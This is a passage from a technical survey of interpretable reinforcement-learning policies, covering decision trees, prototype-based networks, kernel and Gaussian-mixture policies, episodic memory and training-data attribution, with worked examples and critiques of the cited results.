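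One of the learned trees controls a tiger chasing an antelope that moves at random on a 5 × 5 grid. Its eight rules cover all 625 states. When the antelope is away from the left wall and the top edge, the tree sends the tiger up from the two lowest rows and down from the other three. This choice depends only on the tiger's row, so if the antelope is in the bottom row and the tiger is just above it, the tiger moves away. Xiong and colleagues wrongly describe the tiger as moving up when it is below its prey, an error that any reader of the tree can correct.

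### Copy a large policy or train the small one?

The older way to get a tree is distillation. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced the best-known method, VIPER, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It starts from a trained neural network, the expert, and repeats four steps, which *MAVIPER* (2022) sets out clearly:

1. Let the current tree play several episodes.
2. Ask the expert what it would have done in each state the tree visited.
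3. Add these answers to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Fit a new tree to all the data, giving more weight to states where the expert's value estimates show that the choice of action matters.

The best tree across all rounds becomes the policy. The first step is needed because a tree that makes mistakes reaches states the expert would never visit, and it must learn what to do there.

Distilling a large policy into a small one can work poorly because the best small policy may not resemble the best large one. Suppose the fastest way across a town takes ten minutes and 20 turns through back streets, while the main road takes 15 minutes and two turns. A large policy learns the back streets. A decision tree limited to five rules and trained to copy that policy reproduces only some of the turns and misses the destination. If the tree were trained to minimize travel time instead, it would take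 the main road and disagree with the large policy at almost every junction.

VIPER's weighting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The expert's value estimates assume that the expert will keep driving, so they favor the back streets at the first junction even though the tree can't navigate those streets. Vos and Verwer found that trees of limited size did significantly worse when they imitated an expert, because they used up questions on states that the small policy never reaches. Botteghi and Fasel make a similar argument about polynomials. The earlier method SINDy-RL fits a polynomial to a trained network, and any error in the fit can lower the return.

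Supporters of distillation can reply that it works where direct training has failed. Bastani and colleagues found that earlier methods for learning tree policies could not even handle Cart-Pole. The exact methods need a complete model of the environment, and according to Xiong and colleagues, Vos and Verwer's method took hours to overtake VIPER in some of the larger environments. Pruning experiments by Vischer and colleagues also favor copying, since networks that copied an expert could lose more weights than agents that learned from reward. Direct training has since become more practical. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes DTPO, which trains trees of up to 16 leaves in simulation using a neural value estimate.

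How well a policy can copy an expert depends largely on how small the policy has to be. A tree of unlimited size can copy almost any expert, even one with a complicated strategy. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, distilled agents into trees without a tight size limit and kept most of the return in two Atari games. In Road Runner, the trees earned 99% of a DQN agent's return and 103% of a PPO agent's. These scores come from the full trees, whereas the trees printed in the paper stop at depth three to stay legible.

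Their Lunar Lander results show that a policy that matches the original agent more closely does not always earn a higher return. They distilled a weak DQN agent into a tree and into a logistic regression, which computes a linear score for each action and picks the action with the highest score. The tree chose the agent's action in 78% of states and earned 46% of the agent's return, while the logistic regression chose it in 73% of states and earned 198%. Agreement counts every state equally, although one wrong move near the ground can lower the return more than many wrong moves in the air.

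### Short rules over unreadable features

In the printed tree for the PPO agent in Lunar Lander, one branch fires the main engine if the vertical velocity is below −0.1 and the angular velocity is at most 0.02. In other words, the craft is falling and is not turning much in one direction, so it brakes. The tree for Ms. Pacman has a branch of the same length, which takes action 7 if

F₁₃ > 0.81, F₇ ≤ 1.97 and F₁₁ ≤ 20.08.

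Here F₇, F₁₁ and F₁₃ are three of the 16 numbers that a convolutional network computes from the last four frames. The rule is just as easy to apply, but a person cannot tell from it whether the agent is avoiding a ghost or going after a pellet. The rule may not be sparse in its inputs either, since each of the 16 numbers can depend on the whole screen. Qian and colleagues list the features' lack of meaning as a limitation and plan to use vision-language models to find features that people can name.

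Sparse polynomials would have the same difficulty with images. Botteghi and Fasel suggest compressing large inputs with an autoencoder, a network that learns to summarize its input in a short code, to keep the number of terms manageable. A six-term formula would then describe how the action depends on the code, but the code itself would still need explaining. Their own formulas are readable because each input is a sensor at a known place. Reacher and Lunar Lander likewise supply positions and velocities chosen by the simulators' designers, so the method did not have to discover them.

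## Choosing actions by likeness to a few example situations

A prototype policy keeps a few example situations, called prototypes, and chooses each action by how closely the current situation resembles each of them. The prototypes can be ordinary screenshots, so the approach can be used with agents that play from pixels. A person can recognize these examples more easily than a rule that tests whether F₁₃ exceeds 0.81, which is short but teaches the reader nothing about Ms. Pacman. Some policies consult thousands of stored states, but this section covers those that keep a few dozen at most.

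### From similarity to action

A prototype policy computes an action in four steps:

1. A neural network, the encoder, turns the current observation into a list of numbers.
2. The policy measures the distance d between this list and the list for each prototype, and converts the distance into a similarity score.
3. It multiplies each score by a weight from a table, which links every prototype to the actions it supports.
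4. It adds up the products for each action. For a continuous action such as steering, the sum is the action. If the agent has to pick one of several moves, it takes the one with the highest sum.

Several of these policies use a similarity formula from an image classifier:

sim = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny number such as 0.00001. The score is about 11.5 for a perfect match and 0.69 at a distance of 1. It then falls slowly towards zero.

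A hypothetical driving policy has three prototypes and an encoder that outputs only two numbers. Steering ranges from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the encoder maps the current camera image to (−0.8, 0.5).

| Prototype | Encoded as | d² | Similarity | Steering weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | (−1, 0.6) | 0.05 | 3.04 | −0.2 | −0.61 |
| Go straight | (0, 1) | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
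| Turn right | (1, 0.6) | 3.25 | 0.27 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The contributions add up to −0.56, so the car steers a little more than halfway left. It steers left because the view looks much more like the left-turn example than the right-turn one. The calculation has only three terms, but it isn't sparse in its inputs, because every pixel can affect all three similarities.

### Prototype-Wrapper Networks

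*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) builds such a policy from a trained agent. Its Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net) freezes the agent and uses all but the last layer as the encoder, f. People choose the prototypes and write the weight table by hand. For driving, the prototypes stand for turning left, turning right, accelerating and braking, according to the code's documentation (Ecosyste.ms, *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*).

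The only parts left to train are small projection networks, one for each prototype, as Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco explain in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*. A projection network h transforms the encoder's output before the policy measures the distance. If eᵢⱼ is the j-th example for action i, the policy computes

aᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · sim(hᵢⱼ(f(s)), hᵢⱼ(f(eᵢⱼ))).

Training is a form of distillation. The original agent plays, and gradient descent adjusts the projection networks until the sums match the agent's actions. The finished wrapper then replaces the agent's last layer and chooses the actions.

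Kenny and colleagues report that their wrapper, PW-Net, does not worsen performance. Borzillo and colleagues compared it with the original agents on two tasks with pixel inputs, running 30 episodes for each of 15 random seeds. In Car Racing, PW-Net's average return was 218.6 and the original agent's was 218.4. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, PW-Net averaged 10.7, slightly below the original agent's 11.9, and chose the same action as that agent in 89% of states.

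A variant with learned prototypes, learned weights and a single projection network averaged only 112 in Car Racing. Because it changes three things at once, we can't tell from this score whether people have to choose the prototypes. Borzillo and colleagues' own method, Shared-PW-Net, also learns its prototypes and weights, yet it averaged 219.4 in Car Racing and 13.0 in Pong. Its prototypes start as the centers of clusters of states in which the agent took the same action. Gumbel-Softmax then assigns prototypes from a common pool to the actions, so two actions can share a prototype. During training, the method repeatedly replaces each learned prototype with the nearest real state, so that a person can view it.

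### Four examples for storing energy

Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems*, applied the method to a simulated solar plant with a battery and a hydrogen store. Every hour, the agent decides how much energy to store or release. They designed four prototypes, one each for charging the battery, discharging it, making hydrogen and using hydrogen. The charging example has a low electricity price, plenty of sunshine and a nearly empty battery. With weights of 1 and −1, the battery's power is

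similarity to the charging example − similarity to the discharging example.

A positive result charges the battery and a negative one discharges it. The battery stays idle when both scores are 3, because the current hour resembles both examples equally, and also when both are 0.1, because it resembles neither. A person would need to see the scores as well as the action to tell these cases apart.

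The wrapper was less successful here than in Car Racing. With both stores and all their costs included, it earned a reward of 7.4, compared with 12.4 for the original PPO agent. The rewards were much closer in three simplified versions. The wrapper earned 23.6 against the original agent's 24.4 when using the stores cost nothing, 15.7 against 14.7 with only the battery, and 7.5 against 7.7 with only hydrogen. The 40% loss occurred in the most realistic version, so an operator could not assume that the wrapper would preserve the original agent's performance.

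### ProtoX: examples learned from recordings

Unlike PW-Net, which needs access to the agent's internal layers, *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) needs only a recording of the agent's observations and actions. It learns its own encoder, prototypes and weights while copying those actions.

The encoder learns first, by comparing four game screens at a time. Two are close together in time and received the same action, and training pulls their encodings together. The third is also close in time but received a different action, and the fourth comes from much earlier or later, so training keeps the encodings of these two apart from the others. As a result, the encoder mostly groups screens that look alike.

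In Super Mario Bros., a hole and a pipe look quite different, but the agent needs to jump in both situations. ProtoX therefore adds a linear layer A after the encoder, which can move the two situations closer together. A penalty on ‖AᵀA − I‖² keeps A close to a distance-preserving transformation, so that it does not undo the visual grouping.

The prototypes begin as adjustable lists of numbers. Every 25 passes through the data, ProtoX replaces each prototype with the encoding of the nearest recorded state. After training, it merges duplicates and adds up their weights. On one Mario level, merging reduced 350 prototypes to 17.

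Ragodos and colleagues compared ProtoX with an ordinary neural network trained on the same 30,000 recorded decisions. The table shows how often each predicted the original agent's action. The last two columns cover only moments when the agent changed its action. Actions at these moments are harder to predict because the screen has barely changed.

| Game | Prototypes | ProtoX | Ordinary network | ProtoX, at changes | Ordinary network, at changes |
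|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 33 | 95% | 95% | 84% | 80% |
| Seaquest | 42 | 96% | 98% | 87% | 99% |
| Mario 1-1 | 17 | 93% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| Mario 8-3 | 12 | 95% | 99% | 89% | 99% |

ProtoX predicts the original agent's actions well, but that agent still chooses them, and Ragodos and colleagues do not aim for a high return. Rudin's objection to separate explanations therefore applies, since ProtoX can correctly predict a jump but give a reason the agent never used. PW-Net is less prone to this problem because its own calculation produces the action.

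### Principal Prototype Analysis: choosing the examples automatically

People can pick a good picture of a left turn, but they would struggle to pick typical states for a simulated humanoid with 17 motor controls. Vamshi and Yang (2026) automate this choice in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. Their method first selects one real state for each action class, then trains a PW-Net with those states as its prototypes.

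The first stage records the trained agent's encoded states and labels each with its action. For continuous actions, the label is the control with the largest absolute value. A one-layer network g then maps the encoded states into a 50-dimensional space, where each label has a "proxy", an adjustable point that represents it. Training minimizes the sum of two losses.

The proxy-anchor loss is meant to pull states towards the proxy of their own class and push them away from the others. The paper's formula has the wrong signs for this because it uses distances where the original version used similarities. Minimizing it as printed would push states away from their own proxy, so this is presumably a misprint.

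The manifold loss preserves the shape of the data. Vamshi and Yang assume that the encoded states lie on a curved surface made up of small, nearly flat pieces. They build each piece from a state and its neighbors, and add a neighbor only if a three-dimensional flat piece still describes all the members well. The loss is

Σ (δ(1 − sᵢⱼ) − ‖g(zᵢ) − g(zⱼ)‖)²,

where zᵢ and zⱼ are two encoded states, δ = 2, and sᵢⱼ is their similarity along the surface. The loss is smallest when states with a similarity of 1 sit at the same point and states with a similarity near 0 sit two units apart. The similarity falls much faster for a state that lies off the piece than for one farther along it. With the settings from their parameter tests, a state one unit along the piece has a similarity of 0.71, while a state one unit off it has 0.06.

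After training, the recorded state nearest to each proxy becomes that class's prototype. The second stage keeps the prototypes fixed and trains the projection networks as before. The table gives average returns.

| Task | Original agent | PW-Net | Automatic prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.6 | 220.7 | 220.9 |
| BipedalWalker | 312.3 | 308.3 | 312.1 |
| Humanoid Standup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 |
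| Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 218.0 |
| Acrobot | −85.5 | −84.7 | −83.1 |

Automatic selection lowered the return by almost nothing. The only large difference is in Pong, and it is hard to interpret. Vamshi and Yang took PW-Net's Car Racing and Pong scores from the 2023 paper instead of running PW-Net again, although they say that only the choice of prototypes differs between the methods. In Humanoid Standup and Acrobot, "PW-Net" used class averages because nobody had chosen examples by hand.

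Adding prototypes in BipedalWalker raised the return until it leveled off. In Pong, adding prototypes raised the return and then lowered it, which Vamshi and Yang attribute to noise in the pixel encoding.

The labels create a problem for explanations. Car Racing has separate classes for steering left and right, but the method ignores the sign of joint torques, so 0.9 and −0.9 fall into the same class and a single example has to represent two opposite movements.

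Vamshi and Yang also asked 50 people to predict whether the racing car would drive safely in 20 scenes. Half saw the prototypes, and the other half read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. In the ten unfamiliar scenes, where the car failed, the group with prototypes gave lower safety ratings. Both groups rated the ten ordinary scenes similarly, so the prototypes did not simply make people more suspicious. When people rated how well each picture represented its action, they rated the hand-picked ones slightly higher for every action except accelerating.

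The methods above all start from a trained agent. *This State Looks Like That* instead introduces ProtoSAC, which puts the prototypes in the actor of soft actor-critic (SAC) and learns them from reward. Each prototype has its own distribution over actions, and the policy blends these distributions according to how similar the current state is to each prototype. ProtoSAC matched the performance of ordinary SAC on eight continuous control tasks.

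### In what respect are two situations alike?

Suppose PW-Net steers left because the current view closely matches the left-turn example. A person can see both pictures but can't tell from the similarity score which part of them matters. It could be the bend in the road, the color of the grass or the speed display.

If the projection network is a single linear layer with matrix H, the distance between the current state and an example is

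‖H(z − z*)‖,

where z and z* are their encodings. Any difference that H turns into zero has no effect, so two views that look completely different can count as identical. Training decides which differences count, and neither H nor the encoder is any easier to read than the original agent. Nauta (2023), in *PIP Net Patch Based Intuitive Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, describes the same problem in image classifiers as a "semantic gap" between similarity in the hidden space and similarity in the picture.

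PW-Net's explanations may also be partly circular. Its weights are fixed and it is trained only to agree with the original agent, so training has to make the similarity to the left-turn example high whenever the original agent turns left, whatever the reason for the turn. Explaining a left turn by its similarity to that example may therefore add little beyond the fact that the original agent would have turned left.

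The returns don't show whether the examples explain the policy's actions. Examples chosen by people, by simple rules and by Principal Prototype Analysis all produced policies about as good as the originals, so the projection networks can apparently adapt to many different examples. The choice does matter, since prototypes from k-means clustering scored −1.6 in Car Racing. But that baseline, as Xiong and colleagues describe it, also learns its final weights, which may have contributed to the low score. A useful test would be to give PW-Net randomly chosen examples. If it still drove well, its return would not be evidence that the examples explain its actions.

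### Making the comparison readable

To show which part of a prototype produces a match, Ragodos and colleagues cover one patch of the prototype at a time and measure how much the similarity changes. They tested this on a Mario agent that never jumps and always runs into the first enemy. Their method, ProtoX, matched the moment of collision to a screen with open ground ahead, and only the sky affected the similarity. For a good agent, the match depended on the area around Mario as he jumped.

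The map shows what ProtoX uses, and ProtoX never had access to the agent's network, so the map does not establish Ragodos and colleagues' conclusion that the bad agent relies only on the sky. ProtoX can imitate an agent that never jumps without using information about enemies, even if the agent uses it. Covering patches is still a good way to find out what a prototype policy compares, and in PW-Net the prototype policy chooses the actions.

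Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, avoid the hidden space altogether. Their policy measures distance directly on the robot's readings:

wₖ = cₖ · exp(−τ‖s − sₖ‖²),

where sₖ is a prototype, cₖ is its learned weight and τ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The average action is the sum of the prototypes' actions, each multiplied by its wₖ, divided by one plus the sum of all the wₖ. Far from every prototype, the average action therefore shrinks towards zero. Neural networks still estimate the return during training, but the policy doesn't contain one.

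A person can see in what respect two states are alike, because the squared distance between them is a sum with one term for each reading. For example, they can see whether a knee angle accounts for most of the distance. Ten prototypes were enough for a four-legged robot with 28 readings to walk. The prototypes have to be states that the robot visited. When Akrour and colleagues let gradient descent move them freely, the policy became much harder to interpret.

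The drawback is that every reading counts equally, whether or not it matters for the action, and changing a reading's units changes its influence. The approach also does not work well for images, because a ball moving slightly across the screen changes many pixels even when the right action stays the same. Akrour and colleagues leave the problem of learning a suitable distance for images to future work.

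Another reply is to replace the examples with named concepts. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024) does this with CW-Net, a successor to PW-Net that was tested on a real car. The car's planner considers 146 possible paths at a time and picks the one that looks most like human driving. CW-Net scores each path on eight or ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", then ranks the paths using only those scores. People labeled the concepts in the training data.

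A named score shows the driver what the planner has supposedly recognized. But the score is no longer tied to a particular example, and Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net cannot show why it classified a vehicle ahead as stopped.

In simulation, CW-Net drove within 1% of the original planner on every measure, but its average precision in recognizing the concepts was only 23%, so most of its detections were wrong. If CW-Net's choices depended only on whether each named concept was present, this many errors should have hurt its driving. But the concept scores are graded numbers, which can carry other information that the next layer uses. A score labeled "close to another vehicle" may therefore depend on much more than nearby vehicles.

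Wrong scores can still be useful. During tests on a closed course, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose just before each stop, although there was no vehicle. The driver blamed the cone, but after the team removed it, the car still stopped in the same place, with a similar rise in the score.

In another test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the cyclist score stayed below 1%. Separate safety rules had stopped the car. The team later found that the planner had no suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist.

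## Policies that consult stored states and past episodes

A prototype policy uses a short list of examples. Other policies store the agent's own experience throughout training, so the store can grow to hundreds of thousands of entries. A stored state can serve as a precedent that helps explain an action, provided that only a few stored states influence that action.

### Actions as sums over stored states

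A kernel policy computes its action as

h(s) = w₁κ(s, s₁) + w₂κ(s, s₂) + …,

where s₁, s₂ and so on are stored states and the w's are their weights. The kernel κ measures similarity. It is 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 with distance. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖s − sⱼ‖²/2), with the readings rescaled first.

Suppose a cart has to stay at a mark, and its policy has stored three positions relative to the mark: −1 with weight 2, 1 with weight −2, and 4 with weight −1. When the cart is at 0.5, its similarities to these positions are 0.32, 0.88 and 0.002. The force on the cart is their weighted sum, 0.65 − 1.77 − 0.00 = −1.12, which pushes it back towards the mark. The stored position at 1 contributes most of that force. At position 10 every similarity is practically zero, so the policy applies almost no force even though the cart is far from the mark.

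The store grows because of how such a policy learns. Paternain, Bazerque and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Policy Gradient Ascent in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, train one by repeating three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a random number of steps and stop in some state s.
2. From s, estimate the return after a randomly chosen action a, and again after its mirror image on the other side of the policy's usual action h(s).
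3. Add s to the store, with a weight proportional to the difference between the two returns times a − h(s).

If pushing harder than usual earned more than pushing less, the new entry makes the policy push harder in s and in similar states. But every update adds an entry, and training took between 10,000 and 100,000 updates.

### Projecting onto fewer states

Paternain and colleagues therefore prune the store after each update. For each stored state, they calculate how much error would result from deleting it and refitting the weights of the others to reproduce the whole policy. They delete the state whose removal causes the smallest error, refit the weights, and repeat until the next deletion would push the error above a preset limit.

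For example, suppose a store has only two states, one at position 1 with weight −2 and one at position 1.1 with weight −1. Their kernels are almost the same function, so deleting the state at 1.1 and changing the other weight to about −3 leaves a squared error of only 0.01. If the second state were at position 3 instead, deleting it would leave an error of 0.98, so the state would probably stay.

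Paternain and colleagues prove that the number of stored states then stays below a fixed limit, however long training lasts. However, the policy only gets near a point where small changes stop improving the return, and a larger error budget allows it to stay farther away. In their experiments, about 40 states were enough for Mountain Car and 120 for Cart-Pole.

Pruning changes what an entry means. A new entry's weight records which of two actions worked better when tried in that state. After refitting, the weight also compensates for deleted neighbors, so it no longer describes anything that happened there. Some entries may not come from experience. In Mountain Car, doing nothing avoids the penalty for pushing, so training can get stuck on a policy that leaves the car still. To prevent this, the researchers placed two kernels by hand before training, one of them at position 0.65, although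 the car's position never exceeds 0.6.

Even when the store is small, many states can influence each action. If the published kernel widths for Mountain Car are ordinary variances, two states at opposite extremes of velocity still have a similarity of about 0.5 when their positions match. A typical action would then combine contributions from many of the 40 stored states, some in favor of pushing left and some in favor of pushing right.

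### Adding a state only when the others cannot replace it

A policy can test each state before storing it, instead of adding every state and deleting some later. It rejects a new state that is approximately linearly dependent on the store, meaning that a weighted sum of the stored states' kernels nearly reproduces the new state's kernel. In the example above, a store that already holds position 1 would reject 1.1 and accept 3.

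Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use a looser version of this test. Their policy stores every state until it reaches a cap of 384, 1,024 or 4,096, depending on the task. After that, it tests each new state, and any that passes replaces a stored one. The number of stored states therefore depends mostly on the cap. According to the paper, the new state replaces the one with the largest past approximation error. Paternain and colleagues delete the state with the smallest error, because the others can best make up for its loss. Unless the paper misdescribes its rule, the newer method may discard the states that are hardest to replace.

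The method's main addition is to weight each reading by its importance when measuring the distance between two states. The policies of Akrour and colleagues count every reading equally, while Li and colleagues multiply the squared difference in each reading by that reading's Shapley value (SHAP is a family of methods for estimating these values). For example, a critic might estimate a return of 10 given neither of two readings, 14 given only the angle, 11 given only the speed, and 17 given both. Adding the angle raises the estimate by 4 if it comes first and by 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. Adding the speed raises the estimate by 1 or 3, so its Shapley value is 2.

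These values measure influence on the expected return rather than on the action. MaDi's masks have the same weakness. The importance weights also have a small positive minimum, so no reading drops out completely.

The table gives average returns over ten random seeds. The fourth column is an earlier kernel method that treats all readings alike.

| Task | SHAP-weighted kernels | Same method without SHAP | Earlier kernel method | SAC | PPO |
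|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −140 | −719 | −900 | −161 | −205 |
| BipedalWalker | 279 | 264 | 225 | 314 | 202 |
| Ant | 962 | 954 | 965 | 3,764 | 677 |

The importance weights made a very large difference on Pendulum, which has three readings, and almost none on Ant, which has 105. Li and colleagues conclude that such kernel policies cannot represent good enough behavior for Ant. They also praise the policy's stability, since adding noise with a variance of 0.01 to the readings reduced its Ant return only from 962 to 955. A simpler explanation for both results is that the kernel policies may have learned little more than to stand still. In the standard version of Ant, the robot earns one point per step for staying upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so standing still scores close to 1,000. The noise results on BipedalWalker are more convincing, because a robot has to walk to score well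 there. With the same noise, SAC fell from 314 to 252, while the kernel policy stayed at 273.

The cap for Ant also shows that "sparse" is a relative term. A full store of 4,096 states with 105 readings each contains 430,080 numbers, several times the number of weights in an ordinary SAC actor. The store is small compared with everything the robot experienced, but still far too large for a person to read.

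### Gaussians that training can move

If the centers of the kernels don't have to be real states, far fewer may be enough. Vu and Slavakis (2025), in *Online Reinforcement Learning via Sparse Gaussian Mixture Model Q-Functions*, estimate the return from each action as

Q(s, a) = Σₖ ξₖ(a) · exp(−(s − mₖ)ᵀCₖ⁻¹(s − mₖ)).

Each component k is a bump centered at mₖ, and the matrix Cₖ sets its width and tilt. Training adjusts mₖ, Cₖ and a separate weight ξₖ(a) for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

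To remove components, Vu and Slavakis write each weight as a product of three numbers, ξ = v₁v₂v₃, and penalize v₁² + v₂² + v₃². For a given ξ, this sum is smallest when the three factors have equal size, which makes it 3|ξ|^(2/3). The slope of that penalty, 2|ξ|^(−1/3), determines how strongly it pushes a weight towards zero. The slope is 2 for a weight of 1 and 20 for a weight of 0.001, so small weights shrink towards zero while large ones change little. An L1 penalty has the same slope for both. The sum of squares is also smooth, whereas |ξ|^(2/3) has a sharp corner at zero that gradient descent handles badly.

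On Lunar Lander, the method reduced 500 components to 18. Each component has eight parameters for its center, 36 for its shape and four for its action weights, so the 18 components have 864 in total. A DQN with two layers of 128 units has about 18,000 parameters.

*Sparse Gaussian-Mixture-Model Q-Functions via Hadamard Overparametrization for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Vu and Slavakis, 2026), a longer follow-up, repeated the training with ten seeds. The 500-component model shrank to one about as complex as a model with 20 to 50 components. In the plotted learning curves, the sparse model matches the full model's return on Lunar Lander and exceeds it on Flappy Bird, though with a large variance. The full model was unstable on Flappy Bird, and a model with 100 components from the start did better. Vu and Slavakis argue that starting with many components and removing most of them works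 better than starting with few, because the remaining components end up in more useful places. The right penalty depends heavily on the task, and was 500 times stronger for Lunar Lander than for Flappy Bird.

The surviving components are meant to make the model readable, since each covers a definite region of the state space. Their centers lie mostly where the lander flies. But the plots show only the lander's position, two of its eight readings, so components that overlap there may apply at different speeds. The components also describe expected return, and one that adds the same amount to every action's estimate doesn't affect which action the agent takes. To explain a choice, one would need to plot the difference between two actions' estimates.

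The method is limited to short lists of readings, because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of readings. Vu and Slavakis think it cannot yet handle images.

### Looking up the nearest memories

Neural episodic control, which Pritzel and colleagues introduced in 2017, can work with images because a neural network first encodes each screen as a short list of numbers. The agent keeps a separate table for every action. Each entry pairs an encoded state with an estimate of the return that followed when the agent took that action. To evaluate an action, the agent finds the 50 entries in its table that are nearest to the current state and averages their returns, with weights

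wᵢ = kᵢ / Σⱼ kⱼ, where kᵢ = 1/(dᵢ² + 0.001)

and dᵢ is the distance to entry i. It then takes the action with the highest average. A successful move can influence the next similar situation immediately, whereas a DQN needs many small weight updates to learn from it.

A table can hold half a million entries, too many for anyone to check the policy by reading them all, but each estimate depends on only 50 entries. How much of the estimate a single entry explains varies from step to step. If one entry has a squared distance of 0.001 and the other 49 have a squared distance of 1, the nearest one gets 91% of the weight. If all 50 are equally far away, each gets 2%. Even a dominant entry explains only one action's estimate. In a game with 18 actions, the choice depends on up to 900 entries, including those that produced the lower estimates for the other 17 actions.

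Checking a policy in advance therefore requires a small store. Understanding a single action requires that the policy read few entries, and the action can be traced to a single precedent only if one of those entries has most of the weight. The Mountain Car policy stores only 40 states, few enough to check in advance, but it may not read few entries for each action or give most of the weight to one. Neural episodic control has too large a store to check in advance, though one entry sometimes dominates its reads.

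Retrieval-augmented agents use a second trained network to search a collection of past episodes and pass what it finds to the policy. This is more flexible than averaging returns, because the network can learn what to look up, but it is harder to interpret. In neural episodic control, an entry's weight shows exactly how much it contributed to the estimate. When a policy network receives a retrieved episode as an extra input, it may rely on it heavily or ignore it, and the retrieval itself does not show which.

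Long episodes pose a further problem because an agent may need one detail from thousands of steps ago. The hierarchical memory that Lampinen and colleagues described in 2021 divides the past into chunks and keeps a summary of each. The agent first compares its current situation with all the summaries, then attends in detail only within the few most relevant chunks. As with AttentionAgent's patches, the unselected chunks still have some influence, because the agent uses their summaries when choosing which chunks to read.

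An agent can also remember without storing episodes. The world-model agent DreamerV3 carries information forward in the state of a recurrent network, and researchers have found small circuits inside it that serve as memory. These circuits are sparse in that few units hold the information. But they contain no past situation that a person could look at, so an explanation has to describe what the units encode.

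### A list of key decisions

Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, use a memory to summarize a whole episode. Their agent combines a neural network with a limited set of remembered states, each with its own value estimate. The memory concentrates on states whose value the network predicts badly. At each step, the agent finds the closest remembered state and computes

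V = β · (memory's value) + (1 − β) · (network's value),

where β is 1 for an exact match and falls exponentially with distance. Only one memory is read at each step, and β shows how much it counts.

After training, the agent plays a test episode while a program records, at every step, the closest memory, its β and the action taken. If the same memory appears several times, the program keeps only the entry with the highest β. It then deletes all entries with β below 0.5. This leaves a short list of states and actions in the order they occurred. In Mountain Car, one agent produced different lists from different starting points. The car needed only one backward push before the final climb when it started close to the goal, but more swings when it started farther away.

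To test the lists, Blakeman and Mareschal gave them to new agents. Whenever a new agent came close to a listed state, it could use the listed action and value. In two grid worlds, new agents given a fully trained agent's list solved the task in about 250 episodes, much faster than agents without a list. Lists from earlier in training also sped up learning at first but often led to a lower final return. In Mountain Car, agents with a list earned more on average, though the best one did no better than the best agent without a list.

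The test involved no people, and the speedup doesn't show that the listed decisions were the important ones. In the grid worlds, randomly selected memories used in the test episode helped nearly as much. Random selection did much worse in Mountain Car, which suggests that selecting by β is useful there. But the lists came from the best agent in each group and included its value estimates, so new agents also benefited from everything that agent had discovered.

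The memories also may not have caused the listed actions. A high β means that the current state is close to a remembered one, and the agent remembers states because the network misjudged their value. Neither implies that the action mattered. StateMask, described at the start, tests a step's importance by replacing the action with a random one, and the same test would work here. The combined value selects the action only in agents without a separate policy network. An agent with such a network uses the value to train it, so the memory may not affect the action during the test episode. This probably applies to Mountain Car, where the agent chooses from a continuous range of forces.

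### Experiences that shaped the policy during training

A kernel policy uses its stored states to choose actions, so deleting one can change what it does next. Most agents also keep past experiences in a replay buffer, but only to train on. Deleting that buffer after training doesn't change how the agent acts, because the experiences then influence it only through the weights they helped to set.

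Stored experience can strongly affect what a policy learns, even if the finished policy does not consult it. The agents of Vu and Slavakis, for example, learn this way from a buffer of 100,000 past steps. The researchers compared training runs that differed only in how they picked steps from this buffer. Drawing equally from five clusters of different situations gave the best results on Flappy Bird, especially with the sparse model. On Lunar Lander, this method did worse than drawing at random.

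Training-data attribution tries to identify the experiences behind a given behavior. The usual starting point is a single training step on one record z, which changes the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), where ℓ is the training loss and η is the step size. If f measures the behavior of interest, such as the probability of braking in a certain state, the step changes it by approximately

−η ∇f · ∇ℓ(z).

The result is positive if the record made braking more likely and negative if it made braking less likely. Computing this for every record gives a ranking, and the few records at the top are the explanation.

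This works best for a fixed set of data. In reinforcement learning, each record can also change which records the agent collects later. Suppose an agent finds a key by chance in the first round of training, then spends ten rounds learning to open doors with it. The later records show how it learned to open doors, but the agent collected them only because it had found the key.

Hu and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 with a local form of attribution for PPO, which explains one saved version of the policy using only the records in the most recent training buffer. They measured behavior by the agent's action in a given state and by its return. They also sped up learning by using the attribution scores to filter out records that appeared harmful during training. In the example above, their method could identify useful attempts at opening a door but would not trace them back to the key.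 RL-IF, a method from October 2026, extends attribution over multiple rounds.

Gradient length can distort any such ranking. Suppose ∇f has length 1. A record whose gradient has length 10 but is almost perpendicular to ∇f, with a cosine of 0.1, gets a score of magnitude 1.0. A record whose gradient has length 1 and is closely aligned with ∇f, with a cosine of 0.9, gets only 0.9. The first record ranks higher, although most of its effect is unrelated to the behavior in question.

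A simple check on an attribution method is to compare it with a ranking of the records by gradient length alone. Gradient length does not depend on the behavior being explained, so the same records would rank highest for braking and for accelerating. An attribution method should outperform this ranking before anyone treats its top entries as the reason for a particular behavior.

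## When restricting a policy lowers its return and when it raises it

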